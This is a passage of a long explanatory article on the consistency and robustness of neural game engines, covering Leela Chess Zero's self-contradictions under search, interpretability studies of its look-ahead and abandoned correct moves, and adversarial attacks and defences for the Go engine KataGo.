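With one node there is no search, and the network contradicts itself by more than 0.05 in 53.9 percent of positions. Searching a hundred nodes reduces this only to 31.5 percent, but it removes most of the serious contradictions. Differences above 0.5 fall from 3.2 to 0.07 percent of positions.

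After that, Fluri and colleagues found that the failure rate falls almost in a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. This means that each doubling of the nodes divides the rate by roughly the same factor. Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes takes three doublings and cuts differences above 0.05 from 19.5 to 6.5 percent, a factor of 3. If *r* is the failure rate and *n* the number of nodes, then

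$$r \propto n^{-k}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln(19.5/6.5)}{\ln(3200/400)} \approx 0.53$$

Cutting the rate to a tenth requires 10^(1/*k*), or roughly 80, times as many nodes. Starting from 6.5 percent at 3,200 nodes, the rate would reach 0.65 percent at about 250,000 nodes. AlphaZero's hardware in 2017 could have searched that many in about three seconds, but 250,000 nodes is far beyond the range the researchers tested.

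The estimate also depends on which figures we use. From 100 to 3,200 nodes the rate falls more slowly, and a tenfold cut would take nearly 160 times as many nodes. In the discussion of their blog post, the researchers gave a rule of thumb that the rate halves with every fourfold increase in nodes, so a tenfold cut would take about 100 times as many. Larger differences become rarer more quickly with extra search. The rate of differences above 0.1 falls from 2.6 to 0.5 percent between 400 and 3,200 nodes, and at that pace a tenfold cut would take about 18 times as many nodes.

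At 1,600 nodes and above, no recommended move in the sample changed the evaluation by more than 0.75. Such failures may still occur. If none appear in 400,000 independent positions, the true rate could still be about one in 130,000, and Leela evaluates far more positions than that in ordinary use.

### A search for the worst cases

Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare failures, so the researchers also tried a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by selecting and modifying the best ones. They applied it to board transformations, with 1,600 nodes per evaluation.

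The algorithm starts with 1,000 random pawnless positions. It scores each by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board is rotated by 180 degrees. It then selects high-scoring positions, combines pairs of them by exchanging pieces, and makes a random change to each result, such as moving one piece to another square or giving the move to the other player. It repeats these steps for up to 20 generations, then starts again with new random positions. Each run ended once it had analysed 50,000 positions, the same number as in the random sample.

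| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Genetic search, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Genetic search, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | <0.01% |
| Genetic search, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

The genetic search found two to three times as many differences above 0.25 as random sampling did, and four to ten times as many above 0.5. Its second run also found a difference above 1, which the random sample at this search length did not. Random sampling found far more small differences, perhaps partly because the genetic search only looked at 180-degree rotations. If the random sample used the largest difference among all seven transformations, as the main test did, it had a considerable advantage at the lower thresholds.

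Fluri and colleagues report finding up to nine times more failures, which matches the 0.09 percent in the first run against 0.01 percent for random sampling. The second run found about 20 times as many as random sampling, and in their blog post they put the figure at 40 times. None of these ratios is precise, because 0.01 percent of 50,000 positions is only about five failures.

Many of the failures found by the genetic search are probably variations of one another. With 1,000 positions and up to 20 generations, a full cycle uses 20,000 evaluations, so a run may have restarted only two or three times. Many positions within a run are closely related. Some of the random changes also only rotate or reflect a position, which can reproduce the same contradiction in another orientation.

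The experiment still shows that positions close to a bad failure are more likely than average to be bad failures too, since otherwise the algorithm would have gained nothing by selecting them. A low failure rate on random positions is therefore a poor guide to what a deliberate search could find.

### Stockfish has the same problem

The researchers ran the four checks on Stockfish 15.1 too. They tested it with its neural evaluation (NNUE) and with the older handcrafted one, which that version still included. To make the engines comparable in strength, they adjusted the number of nodes until each version scored about 50 percent over at least 1,000 games against Leela with 400 nodes. The neural version needed about 81,000 nodes and the handcrafted one about 4.1 million. (Elsewhere the paper gives the larger number as 1.4 million.)

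The last two columns show the handcrafted version with its search cut to 81,000 nodes.

| Check | NNUE, 81,000 nodes: > 0.05 | > 0.5 | Handcrafted, 4.1 million: > 0.05 | > 0.5 | Handcrafted, 81,000: > 0.05 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 25.6% | 1.1% | 17.0% | 0.2% | 23.2% | 1.2% |
| Colour swap | 25.0% | 0.9% | 16.4% | 0.2% | 25.8% | 1.0% |
| Forced move | 11.1% | 0.8% | 15.6% | 0.4% | 25.0% | 1.9% |
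| Board transformation | 7.5% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 25.9% | 6.9% |

Differences above 0.5 are about 20 times as common in Stockfish as in Leela for board transformations and nearly 40 times as common for recommended moves, but Fluri and colleagues warn against this comparison because the engines use the scale differently. The researchers used Stockfish's own formula to convert its centipawns to chances of a win, draw and loss, then subtracted the chance of a loss from the chance of a win. With that formula, the value reaches 1 or −1 once a win or loss is sufficiently likely, whereas Leela gives those values only for forced mates. More of Stockfish's evaluations therefore lie at the extremes, where disagreements tend to produce larger differences.

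On the 2026 version of Stockfish's curve, with a spread of 0.199 pawns, a change from −0.20 to +0.20 raises the value by only 0.03, while a change from +0.80 to +1.20 raises it by 0.46. The same disagreement of 0.4 pawns would fall below the lowest threshold in the first case and nearly reach 0.5 in the second. Stockfish 15.1 used an earlier curve, so these exact numbers don't apply to the experiment.

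An engine's estimated winning chances can be inconsistent for a few pairs of positions and still match game results on average. The large differences therefore don't establish that Stockfish's conversion to winning chances is uncalibrated, although the researchers also take them as evidence of this.

The two versions of Stockfish use the same scale, so we can compare them with each other. They play about equally well at the node counts in the first four columns, but the handcrafted version was more consistent. It had fewer large failures on every check, by a factor of two to more than five.

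Either the handcrafted evaluation or the much longer search could explain this. The run with 81,000 nodes separates the two. With the shorter search, the handcrafted version was about as inconsistent as the neural one on recommended moves and colour swaps, and much worse on the other two checks. The researchers call this slight evidence that search length matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation.

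Their caution is justified. The longer search had about 50 times as many nodes, so its large effect is unsurprising. Evaluation quality matters too, since at equal node counts the neural evaluation cut the failure rate for board transformations from 25.9 to 7.5 percent. Still, the results fit the pattern in Leela, where the first hundred nodes removed most of the serious contradictions without any change to the network.

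On colour swaps with 81,000 nodes, the handcrafted version of Stockfish failed about as often as the neural one (25.8 percent), although the handcrafted evaluation presumably scores White and Black by the same rules. If so, a symmetrical evaluation doesn't guarantee a symmetrical final score, and most of the differences must arise during the search, perhaps because the search considers moves in a different order and skips different branches.

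### No results for newer networks

The percentages above are for T807785 at the stated number of nodes, and nobody seems to have published the same four checks on a newer Leela network. The transformers make fewer mistakes on tactical puzzles without search, so they may also contradict themselves less often.

A new study could also test reflections of positions with pawns. Fluri and colleagues tested rotations and reflections only on pawnless positions, but the rules of chess also allow a left-right reflection with pawns if neither side can still castle. *Beyond Accuracy* applied this kind of reflection to language models that judge chess positions. It removed castling rights that the reflected position couldn't have, which affected 349 of 500 pairs. Some of those pairs were then not exactly equivalent, so it kept a pair only if Stockfish's evaluations of the two positions differed by at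 most 80 centipawns and its estimates of the winning chances by at most 5 percentage points.

A stricter version of the test would be easy to run on Leela, because many middlegame positions occur after both sides have lost the right to castle. The standard input format doesn't make left and right interchangeable, so the network would have had to learn the symmetry from its games. The test would also use positions like the ones people analyse, instead of pieces placed at random on a board without pawns.

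## What happens inside the network when it misjudges a position

Without search, Leela's network often produces contradictory outputs. Search corrects most of the serious errors, which start in the layers between the board and the outputs. Researchers have studied those layers most closely in the T82 network. They found that it computes some of its own future moves in a single pass, and that it sometimes favours the right move partway through but outputs a wrong one.

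### Two ways to study the layers

Each layer of T82 produces numbers, called activations, for every square. Training sets them indirectly, so nobody knows in advance what any of them means.

A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from the activations, such as whether a king is safe. If it succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. Researchers usually also train the same probe on a network with random weights to see how much of the success comes from the probe itself. But even a very accurate probe can't show that the network uses the information.

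Activation patching tests which information inside the network affects its choice of move. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy in which the best move no longer works. They then rerun the original position, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the best move's probability falls sharply, the network needed the information stored on that square at that layer.

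The studies below measure the fall in a move's log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. For example, a fall of 1.88 takes the probability from 50 percent to 13 percent.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, first posted in 2021, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to test whether human chess concepts could be predicted from each layer's activations at different stages of AlphaZero's training. Many of these concepts, such as material, mobility and king safety, came from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation function.

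"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" tested how well a simple formula based on concepts such as material, mobility and king safety could reproduce AlphaZero's value output. Material predicted the value early in training, while mobility and king safety became important later. The formula's piece weights settled close to textbook values.

This suggests the value head first learns roughly which side has more pieces and then learns when that is misleading. But the fit only shows that the value rises and falls with these concepts. To show that the network calculates its value from them, researchers would have to change the concepts inside the network and see whether the value changed.

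### Future moves in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether Leela's network looks ahead without search. They needed positions that simple rules of thumb can't solve, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those easy for a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters. In the remaining puzzles, the tiny network gave none of the solver's moves a probability of more than 10 percent, while T82 gave each at least 50 percent. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

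In one position, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook move should affect its choice of the knight move.

For the patching test, the researchers altered each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that made T82 abandon the winning move but hardly affected the tiny network. The difference between the two runs therefore probably involved whatever T82 had learned and the tiny network hadn't.

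In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers, the landing square of the solver's second move (h4 in the example) became important. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move (g6) mattered most. Patching the second move's landing square at layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

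Jenner and colleagues also found a likely route for this information. T82 has 360 attention heads, components that pass information between squares, each with a weight for every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the second move's landing square to the first's. When the researchers set only the weight for that pair of squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

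Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the second move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles, which suggests that the network also computes what the piece could do from there.

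A trained probe predicted the second move's landing square from the network's activations and the first move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights.

The probe and patching results support each other, so T82's success on these puzzles is hard to explain without some form of look-ahead. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the exact procedure the network uses, that they followed only one line of play per puzzle, and that they chose unusually complex positions. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles.

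*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extended the tests to longer lines. Probes predicted the landing square of the seventh half-move, the solver's fourth move, with low accuracy, but still better than probes on a random network. The study also used 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the activations at the landing square of one move's follow-up often made the other move more likely, which suggests that the network compares lines. It is unclear whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

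### Right moves that the network abandons

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that T82 solves, so their results can't explain its mistakes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first posted in August 2025, looks at the failures.

Its main tool is the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. The researchers zeroed the contributions of all later layers, kept the rescaling steps the policy head depends on, and let the policy head compute move probabilities as usual. They then had the resulting policies play one another without search, always choosing the most likely move.

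| Policy read after | Input | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 (full network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 351 | 993 | 1,082 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

Playing strength rises quickly in the early layers, levels off in the middle layers and rises sharply at the end. The last layer alone adds about 600 Elo.

In some puzzles, however, the correct move ranks first at an earlier layer but not at the last one. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. The full network solved 88.6 percent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the results of a later experiment imply that about 450 of the failures, or roughly two in five, were forgotten puzzles. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks. For the look-ahead tests, they used a harder set, the same 8,648 puzzles on which they tested the training search.

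In one example, Black can sacrifice the queen on b1 and give checkmate with a rook on the next move. The sacrifice has a probability of 57.0 percent after layer 13 but only 36.0 percent in the final output, just behind b5 at 36.1 percent, a quiet pawn move that leaves Black in a losing position.

#### Did the network really find the solution?

Early layers often rank captures above other moves, so a correct move can lead at an early layer just because it is a capture. In the larger set, 77.9 percent of the solutions are captures. The queen sacrifice in the example is also a capture, and it already had 62.9 percent after layer 0, long before the layers where the look-ahead evidence appears.

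The researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The second move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers, and probes predicted the second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.

The most direct test used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still led after layer 13. Removing two attention weights, one in each of two look-ahead heads, made the correct move lose its lead in 44.4 percent of them. Removing each head's strongest other weight instead did so in only 7.5 percent. So the correct move led because of look-ahead in a substantial share of these puzzles. The true share could be higher, because the information may also pass through other paths in the network.

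#### What replaces the solution

The solutions in the larger set are mostly forcing. A sacrifice appears in 87.3 percent of the puzzles, and 76.9 percent start with a check. The network instead chooses a quiet move in 68.3 percent of the puzzles. The researchers think the late layers have learned a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these.

To test this, they measured how much each layer's policy favours moves that improve a particular feature of the position. As in the AlphaZero study, the features came from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation. If *c*(*s*) is the score for a feature such as king safety, and *P*(*m*) is the probability of move *m*, the preference is the average change in that score:

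$$\Delta c = \sum_m P(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)]$$

If the policy gives 80 percent probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 centipawns and 20 percent to one that worsens it by 20, its preference for king safety is the weighted average, 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 centipawns. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent or exposed the opposing king, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

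The researchers then changed this preference directly. They used 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games to calculate which change in the activations would make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, and added that change after layer 13. The solve rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent on puzzles from the general set that they hadn't used to choose the strength of the change. This change did clearly better than 50 random ones. The same setting also recovered 71.7 percent of the larger set of forgotten puzzles.

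This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that the intervention only restores forgotten solutions. With the intervention, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles in which no layer had found the answer, and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so a network that plays more aggressively should do better on them. In ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad, the same change could make the network weaker.

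The search usually corrects the policy's mistake, but the final layer slows the correction. Starting from the ordinary policy, Leela found the first move of the solution in 53.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles with 8 nodes and in 97.8 percent with 800. Starting from the layer-13 policy, it needed fewer nodes, finding 75.3 percent with 8. But the layer-13 policy's first choice was right on only 76.7 percent of the puzzles T82 normally solves without search, so simply removing the last layer would fix some mistakes and introduce others.

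### Does the value head make the same mistake?

Most of this evidence concerns the policy, but the value head uses the same layers. Jenner and colleagues repeated their patching tests with the value head's win probability instead of the probability of the correct move. The results were similar, which is evidence that look-ahead also affects the value. However, they used only puzzles that the policy solved.

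*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* compares the value head's output before and after the correct move on forgotten puzzles. The head gives the solver a 21.6 percent chance of winning before the move and 75.6 percent after it, so it also misses most of these wins until the first move is played. We don't know whether it also loses information that earlier layers had, because the layer-by-layer readings and the changes to the safety preference tested only the policy.

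The researchers also checked whether the value head follows the averaging rule for self-play values, weighting each move by the probability the policy gives it.

| Puzzles | Evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Direct | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | −0.15 |
| Forgotten | Average over moves | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% | −0.18 |
| Solved | Direct | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 0.48 |
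| Solved | Average over moves | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 0.54 |

On average, the two evaluations nearly agree. The low value on forgotten puzzles is therefore consistent with play from the policy alone, which usually misses the solution.

But Leela's training games use search, which gave the correct move 93.1 percent of the visits on these puzzles. Multiplying that by the 75.6 percent win chance after the move suggests that the solver should win about 70 percent of such games, even if no other move ever wins. The 21.6 percent estimate is therefore probably much too low, even as a forecast of self-play results. The policy and value agree here because both underrate the same move.

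### The link to inconsistent evaluations

These results suggest one plausible cause of inconsistent evaluations. When the network underrates a sacrifice, it evaluates the position too low. Once the sacrifice has been played, the win is easier to recognise and the evaluation jumps. In the queen sacrifice example, Black's value rises from −0.73 before the sacrifice to 0.99 after it.

The network evaluates the position at −0.73 for Black, but Black can force checkmate, so the correct value is +1 and the evaluation is wrong by 1.73. A recommended-move check would miss most of this error if it used the policy's first choice, the pawn move b5. That move loses, and Black's value after it is −0.99, only 0.26 lower than before, so the original evaluation looks justified.

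None of the three Leela studies measures how often a network fails a consistency check because it abandoned a correct move. The studies also don't compare the layers' activations for rotated or reflected positions, so they don't explain failures under board transformations. They don't explain the tablebase errors or the failure on Plaskett's puzzle either, which involved older networks.

Researchers could test the connection by taking pairs of equivalent positions that the network evaluates very differently and swapping activations between them, square by square and layer by layer. For a rotated pair, they would have to match each square with its rotated counterpart. If swapping the activations of a few squares in one layer removed most of the difference in evaluation, that would show where the contradiction arises.

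## Robustness: failures found by looking for them

On every check, Fluri and colleagues found large contradictions in fewer than one position in a thousand, so someone who analyses ordinary games with Leela will rarely see one. But an opponent who knew which positions cause such failures could try to reach them in every game. Robustness is an engine's ability to keep performing well when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. The main evidence about robustness comes from engines for the board game Go that share AlphaZero's design.

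### Average and worst-case strength

Suppose an engine misjudges one type of position, which arises in one ordinary game in a thousand. Even if it loses all of those games, its average score falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little to show up in a rating list or a reliability diagram. But an opponent who can bring about that type of position in nine games out of ten will win those nine.

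Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability. Let *R*(*A*) be opponent *A*'s average result against the engine, from −1 to 1, and *v* the average result between perfect players, which is 0 if the players alternate colours. Then

$$\text{exploitability} = \max_A R(A) - v$$

Nobody can try every opponent in a game as large as chess or Go, but any opponent whose average score against the engine is above 0 sets a minimum for how badly the engine can be beaten. A stronger engine would also score above 0, but without exposing a particular flaw. Researchers therefore look for an opponent that beats the engine but loses to players whom the engine beats easily.

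In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add a more practical standard. They call an engine human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, taking over from it at any point without hindsight, could not consistently get a substantially better result. They also ask how much computing power it takes to train an opponent that beats the engine, and how quickly extra search removes the weakness.

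### Two harmless stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two meaningless stones to positions from real games and checked whether Go engines still played sensibly. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay inside territory that one player already controlled and changed the estimated winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points. The estimates came from a strong version of KataGo, the leading open-source Go engine, using 800 simulations per position.

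KataGo checked the results but was also one of the engines under test, so it might have made the mistakes it was meant to detect. To reduce this risk, the researchers gave it the best move from the original position as a hint. They counted a bad move only if it lowered the winning chances by at least 50 percentage points and the engine's original move was still good after the change. They counted an error in the value output only if the estimate was accurate before the change and wrong by at least 50 points after it.

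Three amateur players then examined 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 percent of them, and accepted the rest after longer thought. When they saw the better move for comparison, they recognised as losing every bad move by a network without search, but only 70 percent of those by engines with search, because these mistakes were subtler.

When the four engines ran without search, two added stones were enough to make KataGo produce a bad move in 92 percent of games, CGI in 96 percent, and Leela Zero (a Go engine, not the chess program) and ELF OpenGo in 97 percent each. The added stones also made each engine produce a badly wrong value in at least 98 percent of games.

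The researchers tested only KataGo with search, using altered positions from 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. With 25 simulations, it still made a bad move in at least one altered position from every game. With 50, it did so in 13 games, and its value estimate was badly wrong in 11. Even 50 simulations is a very short search, although Lan and colleagues argue that it is enough for strong Go engines to be superhuman.

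These percentages are shares of games with at least one failure, not of positions. An average game had about 600,000 possible altered positions, and the search for ones where KataGo's policy chose a bad move tested about 128,000 per game. Almost every game can therefore contain a failure even if failures are very rare among positions.

KataGo wins more than 99 percent of its games against Leela Zero, but its value output was easier to mislead. For the policy output, the stronger the engine, the harder it was to mislead.

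Many bad moves arose because the networks relied heavily on the most recent moves, which were now the meaningless added ones. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's policy over two move orders, the success rate of attacks that added one stone fell from 84 to 58 percent. Leela's chess networks also receive the preceding positions, so they may have a similar weakness.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent couldn't use the altered positions to win a game, because an opponent can't place two extra stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues also object, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), that the added moves gave KataGo an unrealistic history, in which it appeared to have just chosen a pointless move.

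### An opponent that steers

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo using only legal moves. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy, so it looked for moves that work against KataGo in particular. It trained first against early, weak KataGo networks and then against stronger ones. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

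Their first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Once the researchers barred KataGo from such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the training against the repaired version and found a more serious flaw. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, which Tseng and colleagues say amateurs manage virtually every time.

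This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. Against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which is far beyond human strength, it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary loses to amateurs, and it used only 600 visits and about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute.

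For most of a typical game that KataGo lost, its value output put its chance of winning above 99 percent. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the capture, so a user watching it would have had almost no warning. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss.

*Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes a separate attack on a DeepMind copy of AlphaZero for Go. The copy similarly predicted a win until the end of a game it lost. Its policy gave passing such a low probability that the search didn't consider it until the final moves. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack won 90 percent of games against the copy without search and 65 percent when it searched with 800 visits.

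People can learn the cyclic attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of Wang's team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, lists 6 wins for him in 9 games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

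Without further training, the adversary beat Leela Zero in only 6.1 percent of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5 percent. In a comment on the researchers' summary, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player says the rates were low because the adversary had memorised move sequences that worked only against KataGo. The engines misjudge the same final positions, but they play different moves along the way, which can disrupt the attack by accident.

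### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that a convolutional network may count a group's liberties by passing partial counts from neighbour to neighbour along the chain of stones. This works on a branching chain, but on a ring the partial counts can travel round and the network can count the same liberties again, so it judges the group safer than it is.

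Wu found that breaking the ring usually removed the error, even when the inner group stayed surrounded. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than one game in a thousand. A counting method that fails on them would still work in almost all training games, so the network would be unlikely to learn a more complicated one. Wu was over 70 percent confident in the general idea that the error comes from a limitation of convolutions combined with scarce training data.

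Search helps less than one might expect because the network repeats its error throughout the tree, as it does with chess fortresses. The evaluation changes once the search reaches positions where the capture is close enough for the network to recognise. The engine would play correctly with infinite search, but 10 million visits are far too few to guarantee this.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a variation of the same attack.

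Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, to see whether convolutions were to blame. The table shows how often the adversaries won, by the number of visits the victim used per move. The adversaries used 600 visits per move.

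| Victim | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | | 97% | |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | | |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Adapted cyclic | | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last round | | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained | 81% | 4% | |
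| Transformer | Adapted cyclic | | | 78% |

Retraining worked well against the attacks it covered but poorly against new ones. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Its network receives an input that marks such illegal moves, so missing information doesn't explain the mistake. Most of the other attacks still used rings, with differences in size and shape that hardly matter to a human defender.

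The defences did make attacks harder. After the network had nine rounds of defensive training, a newly trained adversary did well against it at 512 visits but won only 4 percent of games at 4,096. The training also seems to have weakened the network's ordinary play, since the undefended 2022 network won 66 percent of ordinary games against it.

The transformer experiment suggests that convolutions are not the only cause of the vulnerability. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. But the transformer had little training and needed about 32,000 visits to reach top human level, and the adversary trained against it used nearly five times as much compute as the transformer had. A larger transformer with longer training might resist better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which an engine meets only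 opponents that share its blind spots.

In the 2024 Scientific American article *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu calls strong Go engines "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The latest network tested dates from May 2024, so these win rates may not hold for later versions of KataGo.

### Does this carry over to chess?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable exploit against Leela or another top chess engine. In a Reddit thread that xutw21 started about the Go attack, a commenter who was evidently one of the researchers wrote that they planned to try a similar attack on Leela Chess Zero, but no result appears to have followed. A passage on attacks against game-playing agents in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) mentions the two Go attacks but none on a chess engine.

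The lack of a known exploit is weak evidence that none exists. Go players used KataGo for about three years before a trained adversary exposed the ring weakness, and nobody seems to have made a similar effort to find weaknesses in chess engines.

The results in chess are more like Lan's than Wang's. The genetic search for contradictions found individual positions where evaluation fails, and *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) presents generated puzzles that Stockfish often needs a long search to solve. Neither shows how an opponent could reach such positions in a game.

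#### How quickly chess punishes mistakes

Weak play loses quickly in chess, which is the best reason to doubt that the attack carries over. The Go adversary spends much of the game in a position that KataGo could win with correct play, but it can keep placing stones while KataGo fails to detect the danger. A chess player in a lost position usually loses material soon and is then checkmated. An adversary would already have to be strong to survive Leela's tactics long enough to set a trap.

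This argument is weaker in blocked positions, which leave less room for tactics and are also where fortresses arise. Fortresses, like rings in Go, are rare in self-play, and errors in evaluating them are hard to correct by search. KataGo loses the game when it misjudges a ring, but a fortress only lets the weaker side draw, so an exploit based on fortresses would more likely gain a draw than a win.

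#### The size of the board

Chess has 64 squares and 20 first moves, compared with 361 points and 361 first moves in Go. A search with the same number of nodes can therefore cover a larger share of the possible continuations in chess. Information also has less distance to travel across the board in a convolutional network. Chess has no obvious counterpart to counting liberties around a ring of stones.

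But a small board doesn't guarantee robustness. Tseng's transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11. Lan and colleagues attacked a network playing NoGo, a related game, on a 9×9 board without search, and found bad moves in half of 20 games. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* recalls exploiting AlphaZero in Connect Four in 2018 but gives no details.

#### What the training games cover

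Leela's network could do well on its training data overall while handling a rare type of position badly. A type that arises in one self-play game in a thousand would appear in millions of games but still make up a small share of the data. Positions that both sides avoid in self-play may hardly appear at all, however many games the engine plays.

Greater playing strength doesn't establish robustness either. According to Monroe and colleagues, Stockfish gained about 46 Elo in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17, and Leela gained more than twice as much from the transformer. But such figures come from matches against opponents that try to play well, whereas an adversary may play badly on purpose.

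Self-play leaves similar gaps in Leela's training, so it probably has weaknesses that a determined search would find. It is much less certain that a weak player could steer a game into them. Wang's method could test this, because Leela's program and networks are public. The test would need a different measure of success, since draws are common in chess and an adversary that draws every game may be a solid player. The clearest sign of an exploit would be an adversary that regularly draws with or beats Leela from the normal starting position but loses to club players.
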